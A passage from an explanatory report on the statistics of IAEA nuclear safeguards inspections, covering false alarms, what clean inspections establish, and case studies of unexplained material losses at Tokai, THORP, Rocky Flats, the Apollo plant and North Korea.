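This result is less certain than it looks. If inspectors used the average mistake in each stratum instead of the midpoint, the estimate would be −130 kg. The one mistake in stratum 4 also accounts for 72% of the variance, because the method assumes a wide spread when a stratum has only one mistake. If inspectors checked another 45 items there and found no more mistakes, the range would shrink from ±368 to ±208 kg. Stratum 4 is therefore a good place for follow-up checks, although most of the mistakes came from stratum 1.

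Mistakes can also make the test of material unaccounted for (MUF) unreliable. Here, their estimated effect has a standard deviation of 184 kg, compared with 212 kg for measurement error in MUF. According to the manual, if mistakes have a much larger effect than measurement error, testing MUF may be meaningless until the operator's accounting improves.

### Why some alarms arise by chance

A full evaluation of a plant involves many statistical tests, and some will give alarms when nothing is wrong. Suppose analysts run four extra tests in each of seven strata, with a 5% false alarm rate for each test. If the 28 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%. Lowering the rate to 1% per test reduces this to 25%.

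The IAEA manual separates principal tests from supplemental ones. The principal tests are the item checks in every stratum, plus either a test of MUF-D or separate tests of D and MUF. Inspectors choose the joint false alarm rate for these tests in advance, so an alarm from any of them calls for follow-up.

Supplemental tests examine, for example, D in a single stratum, shipper/receiver differences, and whether results drift over time. They help analysts check the assumptions behind the principal tests and find the cause of an alarm. The manual advises against undue concern when a few supplemental tests give alarms, since some will do so by chance.

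One example shows how easily analysts can find a pattern. A laboratory measured the uranium concentration in 86 cans of scrap powder, which it analysed in four batches. The second batch looks different on a plot of the running total. Its average is 81.6%, while the other batches' averages are between 77.9% and 78.8%. A test of all four batches together finds no significant difference at the 5% level, but a test of the second batch against the other three combined does find one.

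According to the manual, this may mean that the plot is more sensitive than the overall test. However, the analyst chose the second batch after seeing the data. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time for a batch chosen in advance, but up to 11% of the time for whichever of the four batches stands out most. The pattern is a reason to ask the laboratory whether anything changed, but it is only weak evidence of a change.

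### Alarm limits of two and three standard deviations

The alarm limit for individual items involves a similar trade-off. The 1982 manual sets it at four standard deviations, while later IAEA methods use three. The table compares limits of two, three and four standard deviations for a sample of 48 items, counting differences in either direction.

| Alarm limit | Sound items that cross it | Chance of at least one false alarm in 48 | Chance of detecting a loss of three standard deviations |
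|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6% | 89% | 84% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.006% | 0.3% | 16% |

A limit of two standard deviations produces too many false alarms for inspectors to call every item that crosses it a defect, but they can use it to decide which items to remeasure, as in the two-stage plan for doubtful items. If they called an item a defect only when a second measurement crossed the limit in the same direction, they would wrongly reject about 0.1% of sound items and detect a loss of three standard deviations 71% of the time. A single measurement with a limit of three standard deviations produces more false alarms and detects fewer losses of that size.

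The improvement depends on the two comparisons having independent errors, and the errors are not independent if the detector always reads low or the operator's original measurement was wrong.

### When to accept an innocent explanation

Inspectors can also accept an innocent explanation too easily. Measurement bias, clerical error and hold-up (material left in pipes, filters and equipment) are common enough to sound plausible, and a dishonest operator can suggest any of them. Under the manual, inspectors evaluate mistakes partly to counter an operator who makes them deliberately to hide a diversion. If inspectors only corrected the entries they caught, such an operator would lose little by being caught.

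A good explanation should account for the missing amount and make a prediction inspectors can check. The evidence for it should preferably date from before the inspectors raised the question, or come from a source the operator does not control.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | An original slip has the right figure, and a new measurement agrees with it | The slip is missing or rewritten, or most errors help to hide a loss |
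| Biased instrument | It misreads objects of known mass by the same amount, and the error affects everything measured with it | It reads known objects correctly, or only some of the items are short |
| Hold-up | Radiation measurements find the material in the equipment, or cleaning recovers it | Cleaning recovers much less than the operator claimed |

The 16 mistakes at the uranium plant show how inspectors might apply these checks. In one entry, the operator has 21.021 kg and the inspector has 22.021 kg. Only one digit differs, which looks like a typing error, although someone could have changed it on purpose. Eleven of the 16 mistakes lower MUF, as a thief would want. If each mistake were equally likely to raise or lower MUF, 11 or more would lower it about 10% of the time, so the direction of the errors is not strong evidence of falsification.

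If an operator attributes a discrepancy to a scale that reads 2% high, the operator should correct every figure that depends on that scale, including those for material that has already left the plant. These corrections may raise MUF in one place and lower it in another. The operator has not adequately explained the discrepancy if they make only the corrections that remove it.

Hold-up is harder to test. According to the IAEA's glossary, operators estimate it mainly with models of the plant or equipment, which are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements. Some of the material comes out during routine cleaning, but some stays in fixed pipes until the plant is dismantled. Rosenthal and colleagues note that plant staff have a strong reason to remove hold-up, because too much nuclear material in one place can start a dangerous chain reaction. So if an operator suddenly claims a large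 hold-up, inspectors can ask whether it appears in the plant's safety records. Hold-up cannot explain why a drum contains less than the operator measured when filling it.

The supplemental tests can also falsely reassure inspectors. After a significant MUF-D result, an analyst who runs the 28 extra tests described above has a 76% chance of finding at least one apparent cause by luck. Inspectors should confirm a suspected cause with new measurements before using it to dismiss the alarm.

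Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the IAEA judges explanations. In its safeguards report for 2000, the IAEA analysed each case in which it missed an inspection goal, without naming the facility or country. FDD found that the reports for 2010 and 2015 lacked this detail.

If the evidence does not settle the cause, inspectors can leave the discrepancy open and look at later balances. Material that was stuck in the equipment, known as hold-up, should reappear as an apparent gain when the operator recovers it. If repeated cleaning recovers almost nothing, hold-up is a much less credible explanation for the loss.

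## What a clean inspection does and does not establish

Suppose inspectors check 46 of the 360 items in the plutonium store and find no defect. They chose to check 46 because, if the operator had emptied enough of the listed items to collect 8 kg, they would have at least a 95% chance of finding an empty one. The clean result does not mean that the records are 95% likely to be true, because the 95% is the chance of finding a theft that has happened, and the inspectors don't know whether one has.

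The 95% chance of detection also applies only to losses of at least the goal amount. The same 46 checks would have a 78% chance of detecting a 4 kg theft from 11 items, and only a 13% chance of detecting a single empty item.

Inspectors also have to complete the checks they planned, and they do not always do so. FDD reproduces figures from 2000 showing that the IAEA did all the work it considered necessary to rule out the diversion of one significant quantity (SQ) or more at 34 of 38 conversion and fuel fabrication plants, six of nine enrichment plants and three of four reprocessing plants.

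### How likely the records are to be false

Estimating how likely the records are to be false after a clean inspection requires a prior, an estimate of how likely they were to be false before it. Suppose operators have falsified the goal amount in 100 of 10,000 stores like this one, so the prior is 1%.

| | 95% inspection | 20% inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified stores that inspectors detect | 95 | 20 |
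| Falsified stores that pass | 5 | 80 |
| Honest stores that pass | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| **Share of passing stores that are falsified** | **0.05%** | **0.8%** |

A clean 95% inspection makes falsification about 20 times less likely, while a clean 20% inspection barely changes the estimate. With p for the prior and beta for the chance of missing the theft, the general formula (Bayes' theorem) is

probability of falsification after a clean inspection = p × beta / (p × beta + 1 − p)

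This assumes that honest stores always pass. If the test has a false alarm probability alpha, the term 1 − p becomes (1 − p)(1 − alpha).

If the prior probability that the records are false is 50%, a clean inspection with a 95% chance of detecting falsification reduces it to 4.8%. It is roughly right to say that the records are then 95% likely to be true, but only when the prior is about 50%. With a prior of 10%, the probability of falsification falls to 0.6% after the same clean inspection, and to 8% after a clean inspection with a 20% chance of detection.

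Neither statistics nor the IAEA's planning method provides a prior probability that a state is cheating. The IAEA analyses the technically plausible ways a state could acquire weapons material, without judging whether the state intends to do so. Two governments that trust a state to different degrees can therefore accept the same inspection results and still disagree about how likely it is to be cheating.

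### Repeating a weak inspection

Ten inspections that each have a 20% chance of detecting a theft have a combined 89% chance of detecting it (1 − 0.8^10), provided that the false items stay in place and the inspections are independent. If all ten are clean, a 1% prior probability of theft falls to about 0.1%. In the plutonium store, this would take ten visits with four checks each, or 40 checks, compared with 36 for a single inspection with a 90% chance of detection.

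The disadvantage of infrequent, weak inspections is delay. With monthly visits, the chance of detection is only 49% after three months. The IAEA estimates that a state with the necessary facilities could turn plutonium oxide into metal weapon components in one to three weeks, but would need three to twelve months starting from low-enriched uranium. Such inspections are therefore much better suited to a uranium fuel plant than to a plutonium store.

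The calculation also fails if something helps the thief on every visit, such as inspectors always using the same rigged detector or always choosing items near the door. If there is a 10% chance that the operator can defeat every inspection, ten visits detect the theft 80% of the time, and no number of visits can raise this above 90%.

The false items may not stay in place either. An operator could borrow material from another plant and return it after the inspectors leave. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting several plants at the same time or by arriving at short notice on randomly chosen dates. If a theft happens halfway through the series, fewer inspections remain to detect it. With only five visits left, the chance of detection is 67%.

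A clean result becomes less informative over time unless seals, cameras or new measurements show that the material is still there. In June 2026, the head of the IAEA (2026) told its board that inspectors had been unable to enter the Iranian nuclear facilities affected by military attacks a year earlier and could no longer account for the material Iran had declared there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Even at 20% enrichment, the minimum for highly enriched uranium, this would be three and a half SQs. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material at several of Iran's facilities.

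### Material that is not on the list

Safeguards specialists distinguish between correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if the declared items are as stated, and complete if the state has declared everything it should have. Random sampling tests correctness but not completeness, because it can select only listed items. Counting the drums in a store may reveal an extra one, but not a drum in a building the inspectors do not know about.

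Suppose there is a 1% chance that the operator has falsified listed items and a separate 1% chance that the state has undeclared material elsewhere. If an inspection with a 95% chance of detecting falsification finds none, the chance of falsification falls to about 0.05%, but the chance of undeclared material stays at 1%. The chance that either problem exists falls from 2% to 1.06%, and checking every listed item would reduce it only to 1.01%.

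Inspectors need evidence from other sources to test the operator's list itself. Undeclared activities discovered in the early 1990s led the IAEA to look for such evidence more systematically.

Transit matching, which compares suppliers' and receivers' records, can reveal material that another country shipped but the state never declared. The IAEA also sends states a quarterly list of unmatched foreign shipments and receipts, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 SQ (16 g for plutonium). Trade records are less useful for uranium that a state mines itself, because no foreign supplier reports it.

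Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with very clean cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles collected, some only a thousandth of a millimetre across. If a state says that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5%, particles enriched to 20% would need an explanation. The cause could be innocent, since inspectors can carry in material on their clothes and contaminate a sample. The team therefore also samples its own hands and clothing before entering.

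Satellite images can show new buildings or unexpected activity at a site. They rarely show what is happening inside the buildings, so they are mainly useful for deciding where to ask questions or seek access.

Many states have accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. These states have to declare uranium mines, nuclear research, the manufacture of certain equipment and every building on a nuclear site, even where no material in the accounts is present. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or usually two hours if they are already inspecting the same site.

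According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images. The number of images cannot be converted into a probability of finding a hidden plant, because the sampling formulas require the total number of items to choose from, and nobody has a list of all the places where a state might hide something.

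The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect the difference between correctness and completeness. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. For another 61 states that also had additional protocols, it could conclude this only for declared material. According to the European Union, 75 states still had the broader conclusion for 2025.

Some states with little nuclear material have not given the IAEA an initial report listing it, because an older version of their special arrangements suspends both their duty to submit the report and the IAEA's right to verify it. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion about these states.

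### The formal conclusion for one plant

The IAEA sends the state two statements about a plant. The first, usually sent within 60 days, describes the inspection and any discrepancies. It is preliminary because some evaluation may still be under way. The second gives the technical conclusion for the whole balance period, which under INFCIRC/153 is the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) in each material balance area, with limits of accuracy.

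Limits of accuracy are a range around the measured value that allows for random and systematic error. For the illustrative fuel plant, with limits set at two standard deviations, the conclusion would be that material unaccounted for (MUF) is 100 kg of uranium, plus or minus 600 kg. The true loss could plausibly be as much as 700 kg, but one significant quantity (SQ) at this plant is 1,875 kg, so this result is strong evidence against a loss of that size through MUF.

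The same kind of statement is much less reassuring for the plutonium plant that processes 800 kg between stocktakings. If its MUF is 2 kg, with limits of plus or minus 16 kg, the result looks normal but is compatible with a loss of 18 kg, more than two SQs. The statement gives a quantity and its uncertainty, and the reader must compare them with the amount that matters.

The IAEA considers these results together with everything else it knows about the state. A team checks whether the state's reports, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments are consistent. Internal committees then review the team's findings. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) says that accountancy and its verification in the field will remain "at the core" of this approach, and that the IAEA seeks to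 give credible assurance because absolute assurance is impossible.

The plan for a state may set numerical targets, such as a 50% chance of detecting gross defects in fresh fuel, but the published conclusion includes no overall probability. The IAEA's report for 2015 also left out how often inspectors met their targets. FDD argued that this omission weakened the link between the inspection work and the conclusions based on it.

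### Is the assurance strong enough?

Some critics argue that the goal amounts are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the significant quantity (SQ) of 8 kg. A skilled state might also lose less plutonium in processing than the SQ allows for, or use a design that needs less.

In a store of separate items, inspectors could meet a stricter goal by checking more items. If the goal amount for the 360 plutonium items were 4 kg, they would need 86 checks instead of 46 for a 95% chance of detection.

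Large plants that process loose plutonium pose a more serious problem for the IAEA's claims. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and meets the IAEA's 1% standard for measurement uncertainty, the standard deviation of its annual MUF is 80 kg. With a 5% false alarm rate, a loss of 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about 6% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to be about 263 kg, or 33 SQs. If the estimated probability of an 8 kg theft was 1% before the inspection, a clean annual balance would lower it only to 0.99%.

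Better measurements and more frequent balances would help, but inspectors cannot remove systematic error by checking more items. At such a plant, they have to get most of their assurance about a single SQ from cameras, seals and close monitoring of the process.

Defenders of the system reply that safeguards need not detect every theft, because a substantial risk of detection is enough to deter a state. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects it to rise as the agency gets better at detecting cheating. The argument is plausible for the plutonium store, where even four checks give a one-in-five chance of detection. It is also stronger against a state that wants several weapons. At the smaller plutonium plant, an 8 kg theft has a 16% chance of triggering an alarm in any one year. A state that takes 8 kg a year for five years would therefore have about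 a 58% chance of triggering at least one alarm, assuming errors are independent from year to year.

The reply is much weaker for MUF at the large reprocessing plant. In Avenhaus's simple model, a 6% chance of detection deters a state only if it values success at less than about a fifteenth of what it would lose by being caught. At a 20% chance, the threshold is a quarter. The state could also plausibly dismiss an alarm as chance, because a plant where nothing had been diverted would trigger one almost as often.

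A weak inspection may deter cheating, but it does not reassure other countries as much as a strong one would. A 20% risk of detection may be enough to stop a state from cheating, but a neighbour who thinks there is a 10% chance that the state has already cheated will still put that chance at 8% after a clean inspection.

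## Unexplained losses at individual plants

Several plants have had discrepancies of tens or hundreds of kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, some of which took decades to explain. Investigators attributed much of the missing quantity to material in equipment or waste, or to poor estimates. Staff at one British plant attributed a discrepancy to paperwork errors, but the missing uranium and plutonium had leaked onto the floor. At a plant in Pennsylvania, nobody has established where all the missing uranium went.

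### How hold-up can look like a loss

Hold-up, the material stuck in a plant's pipes, filters and equipment, raises material unaccounted for (MUF) unless the operator adds an estimate of it to the ending inventory. In plutonium plants, hold-up also collects in gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves that workers use to handle the material.

Understated waste has a similar effect. If a plant discards 5 kg of plutonium in a year but records only 3 kg, the other 2 kg appears in MUF. The table shows both effects for an invented production line that starts clean and gets a thorough cleaning in its fifth year.

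| Year | MUF from hold-up (kg) | Running total from hold-up (kg) | Running total from understated waste (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | −18 | 2 | 10 |

In the fourth year, hold-up adds only 1 kg to MUF, although 20 kg is in the equipment. Analysts who looked at that year alone would probably see nothing unusual. The cleaning then produces an apparent gain of 18 kg. The waste error does not reverse, because the waste has left the accounts and someone would have to find it and measure it again.

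Until workers clean the equipment, a 20 kg loss would look the same in the books whether all of it was stuck in the equipment or a thief had taken 8 kg and only 12 kg was stuck. The US Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* says that more accurate figures for this stuck material, called hold-up, come only when workers decontaminate the building at the end of its life.

The fuel fabrication plant at Tokai in Japan had a large hold-up problem. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, reports that Japanese officials admitted in May 1994 that 70 kg (154 pounds) of previously unaccounted-for plutonium had built up as dust in 17 gloveboxes. That is almost nine significant quantities (SQs), and an average of about 4 kg per glovebox. A spokesman for the operator said it had never expected so much to stay in the production line. The article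 mistakenly places the line at Tokai's separate reprocessing plant.

Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. A constant error of 1% would add up to 70 kg only after the line had handled 7 tonnes of plutonium, more than Tokai's reprocessing plant extracted in its first 25 years. Japan has no nuclear weapons and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the fabrication plant was under IAEA safeguards. There was plutonium dust in the gloveboxes, but the operator would have to recover and weigh it to find out whether it accounted for the whole gap.

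In 2009, workers dismantling the Cadarache plutonium plant in France found more plutonium in the gloveboxes than the operator had estimated. France has nuclear weapons, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige it to accept IAEA verification.

### Waste and the US inventory differences

The United States has published its MUF, which its agencies call the "inventory difference". For highly enriched uranium, the Department of Energy reports a cumulative difference of 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 between 1945 and September 1996, about half of it at government sites and half at commercial ones. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, a government site, accounts for about a tonne.

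In the total, apparent gains at some sites offset apparent losses at others. The Savannah River site in South Carolina, for example, had an apparent gain of 422 kg. Without the sites that showed gains, the apparent losses come to about 3.6 tonnes.

For plutonium, the cumulative difference was 2.8 tonnes by 1994, or 2.5% of all the plutonium the United States had produced or acquired. By 2009 it had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, according to the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012). Workers had recovered about 0.3 tonnes while closing the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and 0.1 tonnes at the Hanford site in Washington State.

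These are very large amounts by safeguards standards. The remaining plutonium difference equals 300 significant quantities, and the uranium difference 128. US agencies oversaw the accounts, which covered a weapons programme that the IAEA did not routinely check. The department attributes much of the uranium difference to imprecise measurements and less rigorous accounting before the mid-1970s.

Waste from Rocky Flats shows how a measurement bias can build up. Between 1954 and 1970, the plant recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho for burial. A joint study by the two sites in 1995 led the Department of Energy to raise the figure to 1,101.2 kg. The original records had included less than a third of the plutonium, mainly because the instruments of the 1950s and 1960s were poor at measuring the contents of waste containers. For 1968, however, the original figure was too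 high, and the revision lowered it from 68.1 kg to 25.5 kg.

The extra 769 kg would plausibly explain most of the 0.9 tonnes still missing from the Rocky Flats accounts. But the revised figures are also estimates, and the department warns that its waste quantities have a wide margin of uncertainty. A 10% error in the revised total would be about 110 kg, or nearly 14 SQs. The study therefore can't rule out a theft much smaller than the discrepancy.

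### The 206 kg gap at Tokai's reprocessing plant

In January 2003, Japan's government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977 (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). By then the plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of used fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium, so the shortfall was about 3%.

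The 206 kg was a cumulative shipper/receiver difference. The shippers were nuclear power stations, which cannot measure the plutonium in used fuel directly and so calculate it with a computer model of the reactor. The reprocessing plant made the first measurement, in a tank of dissolved fuel. A model that consistently overestimated plutonium by 1% would have produced a gap of about 70 kg.

The government, the IAEA and the operator investigated together. Japan's science ministry (MEXT) reported the results in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003).

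| Explanation | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stuck to pieces of metal fuel cladding that the plant discarded as waste | 12 |
| Decayed before the plant measured the fuel | 29 |
| Washed out of filters into waste tanks, bypassing the measurement tank | 106 |
| Not traced to a specific cause | 59 |
| **Total** | **206** |

The first figure came from a neutron detector that the operator developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory to measure plutonium on the discarded cladding. The second was a correction for the time fuel had spent in storage, which was missing from the accounts until 1994.

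The largest item required better analysis of the liquid waste. Technicians found 94 kg of plutonium in the waste tanks and calculated that another 17 kg had already gone to the plant that turns such waste into glass. After rounding, the total was 110 kg, of which 4 kg had passed through the measurement tank in the normal way and 106 kg had bypassed it. The plutonium was in undissolved sludge that staff had rinsed off the filters.

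The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a "computational error", which is a misleading description of the correction. Most of the 147 kg that investigators explained was real plutonium in waste, and errors in the reactor model could explain only part of the remaining 59 kg.

Unlike the US weapons plants, the Tokai plant had been under IAEA inspection since it opened. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan had agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste. The head of the IAEA said in 2003 he remained confident that nobody had diverted material. MEXT based the same conclusion partly on inspections, seals, surveillance and checks of the plant's design, since the accounts alone could not support it.

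Accountancy showed how large the gap was and that it lay between the power stations and the measurement tank. It also helped explain about 70% of the gap. The other 59 kg is 0.9% of the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in the measurements and reactor calculations. The IAEA confirmed the revised figures, but 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities (SQs). The ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long.

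### The leak at THORP

At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) in Sellafield, England, the accounts revealed a real loss that the plant's leak detectors had missed. The plant dissolved used fuel in acid and weighed the liquid in two tanks hanging from the ceiling. Over 11 years, the tanks' movement cracked a pipe that fed one of them. The liquid escaped before staff could measure it, so they found less uranium in the tanks than they expected from the shipping records.

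By the time staff found the leak in April 2005, about 83,000 litres of liquid had collected in a sealed concrete cell. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. The plutonium alone amounted to 20 SQs.

The plant processed fuel in batches called campaigns and calculated a shipper/receiver difference for each one. Differences of up to 0.45% in either direction were normal. Nuclear Engineering International reconstructed what happened from the operator's inquiry.

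| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | The first campaign has a difference of 0.59% | Staff do not treat it as significant |
| 28 August 2004 | Liquid from a sump in the cell contains 50 g of uranium per litre | The laboratory faxes the result because a computer link is down, and nobody enters it until the leak is found |
| November 2004 and February 2005 | Samples from another sump contain 9 g and 61 g per litre | There is no sign that anyone acts |
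| 17 March 2005 | The second campaign has a difference of 3% | An independent check confirms the figure, but staff suspect a calculation error |
| 22 March 2005 | Early figures for the third campaign look normal | Staff think the problem is limited to the second campaign, but speed up the final calculations |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences for the first and third campaigns are 3.9% and 9% | Managers learn of the problem, and staff request a camera inspection |
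| 19–20 April 2005 | The cameras show the liquid | The plant shuts down |

The first result was only slightly outside the normal range. If that range covers two standard deviations, a difference of at least 0.59% in either direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The result alone does not prove a leak, but the uranium in the sump should have been enough proof. The sumps were supposed to be clean, and the inquiry found that so much uranium could only have come from a significant leak. The people doing the accounts and the people receiving the sump samples each had part of the evidence.

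The accounts were also slow. The second campaign lasted almost five months, and its result arrived nearly seven weeks after it ended. Livens and Bodel point out that the accounts existed to meet non-proliferation commitments and were not designed to detect leaks. An instrument meant to measure liquid in the sump was stuck. It had shown a low-level alarm 85% of the time since 2000, and staff had grown used to ignoring the alarm.

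The plant kept running for a month after the 3% result, which these delays do not explain. Everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error. The calculations were complex, which made that easy to believe, and the reassuring early figures for the third campaign seemed to confirm it. Safeguards staff did not alert operations managers until three campaigns in a row had shown large differences. Even then, the managers did not know why the camera inspection was urgent, and they postponed it over the weekend.

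A similar leak had gone unnoticed at the plant for years until 1998. An internal investigation made 28 recommendations, mostly about monitoring the sumps, but nobody kept a formal record of whether the plant had carried them out.

On 18 April, two days before anyone confirmed the leak, staff calculated from the plant's accounts that about 19 tonnes of uranium were missing. The later figure was 22 tonnes. The comparison with the shippers' figures also suggested that the loss was at the front end of the plant. The cameras then revealed the cause, and workers recovered the liquid the following month. The United Kingdom has nuclear weapons, so the treaty did not require it to put THORP under IAEA safeguards.

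A separate discrepancy at Sellafield attracted attention in 2005. The site's published accounts for 2003/04 showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for. The leak cannot explain this, because it probably began in July 2004, after that accounting year ended. The government called the discrepancy an auditing mistake, while the UK Atomic Energy Authority said the figures for the year were within international standards for measurement accuracy.

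An auditing mistake is a different explanation from measurement error. Under the IAEA's 1% standard for measurement error in reprocessing, 29.6 kg would be one standard deviation for a site that processed about 3 tonnes of plutonium in the year. A gap that size would be statistically ordinary, even though it is nearly four significant quantities.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

The best-known unresolved case involves a uranium plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, owned by a private company, the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC). The plant converted enriched uranium into forms suitable for reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap. The US government owned most of the uranium, and the US Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for it, checked the accounts. The IAEA did not help verify them.

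The commission had decided in 1955 not to impose detailed accounting rules on companies like NUMEC. It assumed that they would look after such valuable material because they had to pay for losses, and that severe criminal penalties would deter theft. The General Accounting Office's *Review of Accountability Controls Over Special Nuclear Materials* (1967), an investigation for Congress, blamed this policy for much of what followed.

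The problem became acute in 1965, when NUMEC tried to close a contract to make fuel material for a nuclear rocket. It had received 1,013 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and delivered 713 kg as finished product, so it owed the government about 300 kg. It eventually fell about 67 kg short and had to pay for the missing material.

The commission then examined all the plant's work since 1957 and found that it had lost a total of 178 kg of uranium-235 by the end of October 1965, or about 1.2% of everything it had received. The company had reported only 149 kg. Investigators could attribute 84.2 kg to known causes such as liquid discharges and buried waste. The other 93.8 kg, almost four SQs if it was all highly enriched, remained unaccounted for.

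Nobody had set an expected measurement error for the Apollo plant. The IAEA's later standard of 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication offers a rough comparison, although Apollo's scrap work was harder to measure. The plant had received about 15,000 kg of uranium-235, so one standard deviation would be 45 kg. The unexplained 93.8 kg would be about two standard deviations if the same systematic error affected all eight years, or about six if the errors were independent from year to year.

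**Evidence for process losses.** Work on the rocket contract used a new process that the company called "extremely dirty and dusty". NUMEC argued that much of the missing uranium was in buried waste, in about 700 used air filters, or mixed with material from other contracts. There is good evidence of mixing, since the company returned more uranium in total than it had received under the rocket contract, but with less uranium-235 in it. An earlier inspection had also found more uranium under some contracts than was recorded in the books.

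Mixing uranium between contracts can explain why the rocket contract had such a large shortage. If staff used its uranium to make up losses on other jobs, those jobs would close without a shortage and their losses would all appear on the rocket contract. But mixing does not change the total for the plant, so it cannot explain the 93.8 kg shortage.

The buried waste did not explain much of the loss either. In 1965, workers dug up two burial pits and recovered about 7.4 kg of uranium-235. NUMEC proposed that, until it could measure the filters, it would record them at whatever amount made the contract's books balance. The commission refused.

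The plant's later losses fit the process explanation better. By the end of 1966, total receipts had reached about 21,750 kg and reported losses about 260 kg, again 1.2%. Reported losses therefore continued at roughly the same rate while the commission was watching the plant more closely. Leaky processes or a constant measurement bias would be expected to produce such a steady rate, although it does not rule out theft.

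**Evidence for diversion.** The main allegation is that someone took highly enriched uranium from Apollo for Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The evidence comes mostly from intelligence. History News Network's *Was U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Diverted to Israel’s Nuclear Weapons Program?* describes declassified documents showing that senior US officials in the 1960s believed US citizens had worked with Israeli intelligence to help the programme.

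The most specific claim is that a CIA test near Israel's Dimona reactor detected highly enriched uranium that had come from a US enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, and passed through Apollo. Consortium News reports this, citing a book by the former nuclear regulatory official Roger Mattson. If correct, it is much stronger evidence of diversion than the gap in the accounts, because it would show where the uranium ended up. But it is a second-hand account of an intelligence finding, and outsiders would need the measurements to judge how well they support the link to Apollo.

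Victor Gilinsky, a former commissioner of the US nuclear regulator, treats the theft as established in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*. In a comment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, he says more cautiously that "the circumstantial evidence supports the conclusion" that the uranium went to Israel. He adds that unexplained losses over the next few years were even larger than those found in 1965. This is consistent with the Department of Energy's figures, which show an inventory difference of 269 kg at Apollo before 1968 and 345 kg in all, the largest of any commercial site.

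That ranking does not show that Apollo's losses had an unusual cause. Nuclear Fuels Services, another company, had a difference of 325 kg. In 1965, the commission judged that Apollo's total loss was larger than those at comparable plants, but not unexpectedly so.

The commission found no evidence of diversion but said it could not be certain that none had taken place. In 1967, the General Accounting Office also found no evidence and saw no reason to question the commission's conclusion. A second review, completed in 1978 and declassified decades later, did not settle whether material had been diverted.

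Accountancy established roughly how much uranium was unaccounted for, but not when or where in the plant the gap arose, or why. NUMEC had divided the plant into material balance areas but took stock of the plant as a whole, so nobody could tell which area had lost the uranium. Foremen sometimes lost or threw away the forms that recorded movements between areas. Supervisors had also destroyed many production records, apparently by accident, during a clean-up at the time of a strike in early 1964.

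Commission inspectors warned NUMEC in 1960 that it needed to be able to locate its losses, and they were still recommending improvements in January 1967. Between those dates, they often criticised the company after a detailed survey and then praised its progress after a short visit. Also in January 1967, the commission approved new rules requiring companies that held more than a minimum amount of nuclear material to submit written accounting procedures and take stock at least once a year.

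## State declarations that proved false

When a government misreports its own nuclear material, its accounts may show no discrepancy for inspectors to investigate, unlike those of the plants where investigators explained a gap between two figures. Most of what North Korea, Iraq and Iran concealed had never been entered in the accounts that inspectors were checking.

### North Korea: plutonium of the wrong age

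North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and on 4 May the country sent the IAEA its initial report. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), it declared about 100 g of separated plutonium. Officials said they had separated it from a few damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon, in a single campaign in spring 1990 at a plant there called the Radiochemical Laboratory. They also mentioned a few grams separated at another laboratory in 1975.

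A hundred grams is an eightieth of a significant quantity (SQ) of 8 kg. The ordinary sample size formula would give a sample of zero for such a stock, because a thief who took all of it would still be far short of one SQ. Inspectors also had no earlier balance to compare the stock with.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the gloveboxes where workers had handled freshly purified plutonium. Plant staff had to improvise a way to reach the most radioactive waste, and told the IAEA that some of them had received excessive radiation doses. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States analysed the samples.

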